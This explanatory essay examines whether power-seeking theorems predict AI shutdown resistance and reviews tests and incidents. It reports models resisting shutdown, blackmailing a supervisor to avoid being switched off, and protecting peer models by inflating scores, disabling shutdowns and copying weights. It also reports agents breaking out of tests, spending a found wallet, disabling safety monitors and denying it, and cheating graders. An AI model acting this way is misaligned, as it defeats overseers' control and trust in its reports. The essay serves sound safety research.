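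Turner had earlier made the same criticism of Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, using an experiment with a network that moves a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of cells at the top right. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to go to the top right and sometimes went for the cheese. Turner had predicted something like this from what training had rewarded. If the network's goal had been drawn uniformly from all those compatible with training, this behavior would have been very unlikely, because most of those goals involve neither the cheese nor the corner. For instance, if each goal rewarded a single random cell of a 25-by-25 maze, only 4% of the goals would lead the mouse to that block.

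Another participant replied to Turner that a network can act as if it maximized a reward function without containing one. Turner agreed that we can nearly always find such a function afterwards, but thought finding one does not help us predict behaviour.

Krakovna accepted that the goal set does not generally predict how a network will behave in a new situation. But she thought we could still predict power-seeking, because it would help with most of the goals in the set, including the ones Turner attributed to the mouse. This distinction is reasonable. We may be unable to guess which card somebody will draw but still be fairly sure that it won't be an ace. The prediction fails, however, if training makes the other goals much more likely, and training on human instructions may well favour goals compatible with accepting shutdown. The number of goals that power-seeking helps would then matter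 only for the few agents in which training failed, as it does when designers usually get the goal they want.

Training could also make resistance more likely. An agent that has learned to get past every obstacle to finishing a task might treat a shutdown notice as another obstacle. Thorstad himself expects a model to be more likely to honour an urgent request with good reasons than an unexplained announcement in the middle of a task. His objection removes the reason for expecting resistance by default, but it doesn't establish that models will comply. Predicting whether a model will comply requires knowing what it has learned about shutdown and which features of a situation it responds to.

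### How new the situation has to be

The assumption that the agent can't return to any training state holds in CoinRun, because no move takes the agent between levels with the coin in different places. The swap works without this assumption, as long as we count only unfamiliar places where the agent can stay. But the proof does need the reverse condition, missing from the list, that nothing the agent could have done in training leads to the new situation.

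Suppose that during training the agent stayed in a room that paid a reward of 1 per step and never opened the room's door. Behind the door, it could either shut down for a single reward of 5 or stay in a second room that pays nothing. At γ = 0.9, opening the door is worth 4.5 and staying in the first room is worth 10, so this goal fits the agent's behaviour. If we swap the two rewards behind the door, so that shutdown pays nothing and the second room pays 5 per step, opening the door is worth 45. An agent with the swapped goal would have opened the door, so the swapped goal is not compatible with training.

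A coding agent can take many such actions in training, for example looking for passwords or copying files to another machine. If it knows what these actions would achieve and doesn't take them, this is evidence that it doesn't have goals that would make them worthwhile. The evidence is much weaker if the agent didn't know about these actions or expected its developers to notice them.

Training may also include shutdown itself. Suppose the agent once gave up a steady reward of 1 per step to shut down. At γ = 0.9, every compatible goal must then give shutdown a reward of at least 10. In a new situation that offers the same shutdown state, the agent will refuse to shut down only if it can get more than 1 per step by staying on. Thorstad agrees that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more would improve safety. But he points out that the theorem provides no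 evidence for this, because it simply assumes that training has no effect on unvisited states.

For a language model, whether a situation counts as new also depends on how states are encoded. If the state is all the text so far, nearly every conversation soon reaches states that never occurred in training. But a text that only gets longer never returns to an earlier state, so the only recurrent states are those in which the model has stopped writing, and the theorem would only compare ways of stopping. If states are described by broader features, such as "a user has asked the agent to stop", the agent can return to them, but it will also have met many of them in training. This makes it hard to find an encoding under which a language-model agent meets both conditions.

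### When safe behaviour carries over

Gunter and colleagues, including Krakovna, study the opposite case, in which deployment differs only slightly from testing. They first show that if all near-optimal policies shut down within some average time, this remains true in a sufficiently similar MDP, unless the agent can play dead.

The distance between two states is a weighted sum of the difference in reward for an action and the distance between the states it leads to, calculated for the action that makes this sum largest. Two states that give the same immediate rewards can therefore be some distance apart if they lead to different futures.

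Playing dead shows why a small distance isn't always enough. Suppose real shutdown gives no reward and a new state replaces it at the end of every path. In the new state, one action gives a reward of 0.001 per step and has a 0.1% chance of letting the agent out. The distance between this state and real shutdown is tiny, but a nearly optimal agent will keep choosing that action and escape after about a thousand steps on average. Until then, an observer who sees only that the agent is inactive could easily think it has shut down.

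This result requires us to know the reward function for which the agent is nearly optimal. If the agent has learned a different goal, as in CoinRun, we can't apply the result using the designers' reward function. Gunter and colleagues' bound for language models avoids this problem because it needs no reward function. For small enough changes to the environment, the fall in the probability of eventual shutdown is less than the size of the change multiplied by

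k × 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

where k is the number of shutdown states. In a simple case, λ is the probability that the agent is still running after one more step. With one shutdown state and a 10% chance of shutdown at each step, the multiplier is 110. With a 1% chance, it is 10,100, so a change of size 0.00001 could lower the probability of shutdown by about ten percentage points.

The size of the change also grows with the number of states. It includes the total distance the states' embeddings move, multiplied by half the number of states and by an upper limit on the network's sensitivity to its input. With a million states and a sensitivity limit of 1, a total movement of 0.00001 counts as a change of size 5, and the bound is uninformative. Gunter and colleagues suggest testing whether models are more stable than the bound guarantees.

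A guarantee of eventual shutdown is also weaker than it sounds. If every action has a one in a million chance of ending the process, the agent is certain to shut down eventually, but it will run for up to a million steps on average and could resist its operators the whole time.

The two papers leave out most of the cases that matter for a coding agent. A new user with an unfamiliar codebase changes the input too much for Gunter and colleagues' bound to be useful, but the situation still has too much in common with training for Krakovna and Kramar's theorem to apply. The agent's behavior in these cases depends on how the network generalizes, which neither paper models.

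### Goals that outlast a task

All of this assumes that there is a goal to carry over. Gunter and colleagues suggest that whether a language model has one may depend on how people build and use it. A model with little training beyond predicting text may seek power only because it is writing the part of a character who does. Such a character has no particular reason to check whether its world is real, and may be satisfied with power inside a story. Gunter and colleagues consider such a model less dangerous than a system that uses a language model to plan and is trained on real results, because that system has a reason to get its facts right.

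Thorstad thinks that a model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to learn a strange goal, such as collecting keys and ignoring chests, than a simple agent trained on one game. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it explained that doing so would defeat the purpose of the game. The answer shows that GPT-4o understood what the designers wanted, but it doesn't show whether a model would act on that understanding.

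According to Thorstad, in the shutdown tests of 2025 and 2026, a plain instruction to allow shutdown almost entirely stopped resistance in two of the three models that had resisted most, while the third often continued to resist. Two research groups that studied these results from different angles agree that the models resisted mainly because they were trying to finish their tasks, rather than because of a general wish to survive. If a sentence in the prompt can remove a model's resistance, the resistance probably doesn't come from a fixed goal of staying on.

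Instrumental convergence is still relevant, because even an agent whose goal lasts only as long as a task has a reason to avoid being interrupted during it. A tendency to finish whatever it is doing could produce the same behaviour in thousands of unrelated tasks. But an agent with only temporary goals has no reason to save money or computing power for a later conversation in which it will want something else. To find out whether a model has longer-lasting goals, researchers would have to test whether it does worse at one task in order to gain an advantage in another.

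## Tests and incidents with language-model agents

Many shutdown tests for language models have the same structure as the off-switch gridworld, in which an agent faces a possible interruption and can disable it, but they replace the grid with files, emails and commands. How far their results apply to open-ended agents depends on whether the experimenters set up a choice with one option labelled as shutdown, who gave the agent its goal, and whether the agent could take actions that nobody had listed.

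### A shutdown notice in a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they received a warning that running the command again would shut them down. According to Thorstad, who calls this the most comprehensive study of its kind, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

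Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests, which reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the current task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when they told the model that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

The test included a choice with one branch labelled as shutdown, and the user's prompt supplied the goal. But there was no predefined action for disabling the shutdown, so a model had to work out how to bypass the script.

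The earlier formula for the gain from preventing a shutdown, (g − f)(U − P), also applies here. Asking for the next problem is certain to trigger the shutdown, so g is 1. If the model can reliably disable the script, f is 0. The gain is then U − P, the value of carrying on minus the value of shutting down. For a model that values only the task, this is the full value of the unsolved problems, and the first version of the prompt included no reason to forgo it. An instruction to comply provides one, and resistance should stop once the model values obeying more than finishing.

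Thorstad doubts that these results tell us much about agents whose actions could be catastrophic. Resistance in the test could not harm anyone, the test used only one kind of task, and the resistance that persisted after an instruction to comply came largely from one model. These are fair points, but GPT-5 and o3 became compliant only when the prompt mentioned shutdown, and an operator might not think to mention it.

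### What clearer instructions changed

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to ask for another problem. If it looked at files first and then allowed the shutdown, they counted that as a failure. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

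| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
| --- | --- |
| The instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions say to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| The instructions also say that shutdown comes first and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

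In each of the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had resisted because they had two conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority. They saw the resistance more as a risk of accidents than as evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda.

A perfect score over 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The wording of the instructions also matters a great deal. Palisade had tried clearer instructions too, but some resistance remained. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test, it worked less well than their own.

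In its written reasoning, Gemini wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without an advance warning and in 89% of those with one. The warning reduced the number of non-compliant episodes with this suspicion from about 310 to about 140, and the number without the suspicion from about 620 to fewer than 20. After a warning, Gemini therefore rarely failed to comply unless it suspected a trick. But a model that thinks it is in a test may also comply for that reason, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence about real shutdowns.

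A commenter on the study objected that none of this counts against instrumental convergence. A model may recognize that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. The commenter argued that developers could suppress each unwanted intermediate aim with another sentence in the prompt, but they can't anticipate every such aim.

One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would then be unable to finish its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the narrow kind, together with instruction-following, fully explained the results. The commenter saw no need for a separate general kind, because a model that applied the narrow reasoning to enough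 tasks would behave the same way.

The perfect compliance in the version with shutdown after the task counts against a strong general drive to keep running. For a model that cares only about the maths problems, U and P are equal once it has submitted its answers, so it gains nothing by resisting. A model that wanted to keep running for other reasons would still gain something. We would expect the same compliance from either narrow instrumental reasoning or confusion about priorities.

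### Threats in the office email

In a test, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails. According to Thorstad, the model could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

As in the maths test, the experimenters deliberately set up this choice, planting both the threat and the means of resisting it. But the model wrote its own message and targeted a person instead of a switch, which was impossible in the off-switch gridworld.

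A Google DeepMind study from March 2026 suggests that the wording of the goal explains much of the behaviour in such tests. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that many of the earlier prompts stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without this emphasis, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses hardly ever use such language in their prompts.

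*SchemeArena* (2026) tested whether models would scheme, meaning covertly act against the wishes of the people in charge of them, with and without an explicit long-term goal and with and without pressure. Four models schemed in 22% to 32% of cases with neither a goal nor pressure, and in 74% to 81% of cases with a goal.

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent that already has a goal. The experiments suggest that models pursue power or survival far more often when the prompt gives them a goal. This fits instrumental convergence but leaves open whether models have such goals without prompting. Models also pursue power or survival when the prompt gives no goal, at rates too high to ignore. *SchemeArena* also warns that more goal-directed agents may infer hidden objectives from much weaker cues.

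### Protecting other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether models would protect another AI agent from shutdown without being asked to. They told eight models to evaluate this agent, the "peer", or to manage the files that contained its weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the peer's shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the peer, for example by inflating its scores, disabling its shutdown or copying its weights to another server.

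Kahn reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had a good history with in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, describes the six scenarios. In one, a settings file contains an entry that turns the shutdown on or off, much like the labelled button in the warehouse. In another, the model has to delete files from a server that holds the peer's weights. To save the weights, it has to look for another server without being asked to. This second scenario is much closer to an open-ended setting, although the experimenters still wrote the threat into it. Potter and colleagues also ran scenarios of this kind in software that companies use to build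 agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro again often copied the weights.

This behaviour is hard to explain as a means to the assigned goal, because a model that inflates a peer's score does its own job worse. Protecting a helpful peer could be useful later, and the models did protect cooperative peers more. But they also protected peers they recognized as uncooperative.

A peer's presence also affected how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time on average with a peer present and 1% without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner".

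The replication tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of most effects, but not their size. With 50 runs per condition, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published results by more than 20 points, and Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran that model. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave after its next update.

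The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates did not differ significantly from those for AI peers, which makes a special loyalty among AI systems unlikely. A reluctance to harm others, whether learned from human writing or from safety training, would explain both results. Potter and colleagues list several possible causes, including role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overgeneralized idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve others.

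Three further results bear on the cause:

- In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected peers more than larger ones. In the maths test, the most capable models resisted most, so the two behaviours may have different causes.
- More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. If careful instrumental reasoning were the main cause, we would expect more consistent increases.
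- In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning recognized the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. Confusion about the instructions can't explain these cases.

### Incidents that nobody designed

A test with a scripted choice shows what an agent chooses, but not whether it would seek out such a situation. Incidents during ordinary training, testing and work provide some evidence about this. These incidents usually contain no labelled shutdown, and the agents often do things that nobody had listed in advance.

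The best-known incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. The mitigating factors were that a hacking test suggests hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards, and the test environment may have been faulty.

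Several agents took part in the attack, and they had set up an unauthorized message board. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* quotes one agent, which acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, "task impossible, peers doing it".

OpenAI then began to publish reports of other cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under its new disclosure framework in September. By mid-October the company's page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* gives further details of the latest four, and NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes two more cases OpenAI disclosed on October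 20.

| What the agent was doing | What it did without permission | Did this help with its task? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking a hacking test | Attacked Hugging Face to look for answers | It apparently expected so |
| Doing research on a government website | Got around a block and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds | Probably |
| Completing a task that needed a payment | Spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found | Yes |
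| Looking up public information | Changed an organisation's internal system, kept its access after the changes were reversed, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data | Unclear |
| Working without internet access | Used outside services to get around the restriction, and kept developing this method after the task was over | Not after the task was over |
| Fixing a testing system, with instructions not to send chat messages | Switched off alerts meant for the security team | Only on a very literal reading of the instructions |
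| Copying code from another project | Removed its own monitor, then denied having done so | No clear benefit |

In these cases, agents gained access, money or freedom from monitoring, all of which instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. None of the agents was trying to avoid a shutdown. In most of the cases, people had assigned the task but had not suggested breaking rules to complete it.

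Unclear permissions can explain only some of this behavior. The agent that took the hospital data questioned several times whether its actions were ethical, but went ahead. The agent that spent the cryptocurrency asked itself whether it had permission, then went ahead after reasoning that the wallet was public and its funds "effectively abandoned".

We can't calculate an incident rate from the list, because we don't know how many tasks OpenAI's agents completed without incident. The list also includes only incidents the company noticed. According to Forlini, most of the 19 incidents date from May and June, and months passed before OpenAI noticed or published them. The agent that changed the internal system did not tell its evaluators what it had done.

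### When cheating pays

As an explanation, Forlini cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating. If the scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, it rewards the answer anyway and makes the same behaviour more likely in future. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorized access. In another case, an AI grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

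A small model shows when this matters most. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, that an honest attempt succeeds with probability q, and that a cheat always produces the correct answer. The grader misses the cheating with probability m and otherwise imposes a penalty c. Cheating then earns more on average than an honest attempt if

m > (q + c)/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 and a task that honest attempts solve 90% of the time, cheating earns more reward on average only if the grader misses more than 95% of cheats. If the task is impossible without cheating, the grader only has to miss more than half. With no penalty, cheating on an impossible task earns more whenever the grader misses any cheats. Training on very hard tasks with unreliable graders is therefore likely to strengthen cheating, even if the model never reasons about why cheating helps.

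*Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* also blames the use of imperfect measures of success in reinforcement learning, not models becoming too advanced to control. Astral Codex Ten agrees that training on task success is the cause but sees the result as the kind of misalignment people had long predicted. It argues that such training can make a model want to complete the current task, repeat the kinds of actions that worked before, and gain abilities that make it more successful in general. The last of these desires is closest to Bostrom's thesis, but most of the incidents could have happened without it.

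### Power-seeking as a habit

If training rewards power-seeking often enough, a model may start to seek power where it no longer helps. In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) suggests that trained agents might come to prefer power for its own sake, as well as for instrumental reasons. A commenter thought this still sounded instrumental, because an agent might be biased towards gaining too much power when gaining power is such a common way to succeed.

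Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that reinforcement learning, or the character that a model adopts, could give the model a tendency to seek power without an instrumental reason. The model might also be excellent at well-defined tasks such as hacking but poor at judging whether an action serves a larger plan. It could then succeed at dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of working.

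Tarsney's agent would never do this, because it gambles on absolute power only when its chance of success is greater than the value of its present prospects. Taylor's agent might try with almost no chance of success. Taylor therefore expects this danger to arrive before the danger from rational power-seeking, and recommends paying more attention to limiting models' options.

The agent that kept working on internet access after finishing its task fits this account better than most. It had already found another way to answer, so the access was no longer useful for the assigned goal. But it may have misunderstood when the task ended, or expected to need the access again. NDTV reports that OpenAI doesn't know whether the two agents that weakened their monitoring were overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring, and that the company says it has no "satisfying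 explanation".

### Whether instrumental convergence predicted this

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that people have used the idea of instrumental convergence too vaguely for it to make meaningful predictions. Arepo thinks that even on the most charitable reading, it predicts AI behaviour much less well than a good high-level model should. Arepo, who does not claim to be an expert, also criticizes using it to explain the Hugging Face attack and would like to replace it with a framework based more closely on evidence.

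Others had seen the same attack as a striking confirmation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls the details in an outside report on the incident "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than the post's author had expected. The commenter on Google DeepMind's study also answers doubts like Arepo's, arguing that an agent that never pursued useful intermediate aims would do much worse at almost any long task. The commenter would therefore be very surprised if capable agents did not pursue them.

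Part of the disagreement is about what the thesis predicts. If it predicts only that agents will sometimes seek access or information to complete hard tasks, the incidents support it. But Bengio's account of rewarded cheating makes the incidents equally likely, so they give us no reason to prefer either explanation.

A more specific prediction is that an agent will resist shutdown when resisting helps with its task and accept shutdown otherwise. The maths tests fit this prediction fairly well, once we allow for instructions that outweigh the task. The cases where agents protected their peers, or removed a monitor that was not in the way, fit it badly. Arepo's criticism is therefore strongest when people count every kind of disobedience as evidence for the thesis, and weaker when they state in advance what goal an agent has and what would help achieve it.

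### Evidence that would separate the explanations

More than one explanation may be true, even of the same model. They differ in which changes to a situation should affect the behaviour.

| Explanation | A change that should matter a lot | A change that should matter little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous instructions | Saying which instruction comes first | Saying that a newer model will take over |
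| Persistence in the current task | Moving the shutdown to after the task | Saying that a newer model will take over a later task |
| Instrumental reasoning from a lasting goal | Guaranteeing that a successor will pursue the same goal | Finishing the current task |
| Imitation of human text | Removing stories about disobedient AI from the training data | Making resistance useless for the task |
| A trained habit of seeking power | Changing which actions earn reward in training | Making power useless for the task |

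The tests so far have concentrated on the first two rows. They can't fully separate task persistence from ambiguity, because the instruction that removes the ambiguity also tells the model to give finishing the task less priority. Researchers could avoid this by instilling the goal through further training instead of stating it in the prompt. If the model then resisted a clear shutdown instruction, ambiguity would be a poor explanation. If the resistance stopped when a successor took over the same goal, that would suggest instrumental reasoning.

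To test imitation, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their data includes stories about AI systems that resist shutdown. Researchers replicating the peer study took the more practical approach of comparing three stages in the training of one small model, OLMo-3-7B. The combined rate of misbehaviour changed little, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 points. But copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while behaving better only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Measuring only copied weights would have made it seem that training had removed most of the problem.

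If models cheated because unreliable graders rewarded it, models trained with better graders should cheat less. OpenAI says it has improved its grading, extended its monitoring and blocked live internet access during training and evaluation. To test the explanation, researchers would need to give older and newer models the same opportunity to cheat in a safe copy of the environment. A fall in the number of incidents would not be enough, because a model without internet access has fewer chances to cause one.

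BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* suggests testing whether shutdown resistance can return even when the instructions are clear, by raising the stakes, having a user encourage the model to save its work, or making the shutdown look like a system fault. The last test could be especially informative. A model that complies with a clear request but works around an apparent fault may just be trying to finish its task. If it also worked around the fault after finishing, with nothing left to save, that explanation would no longer hold.
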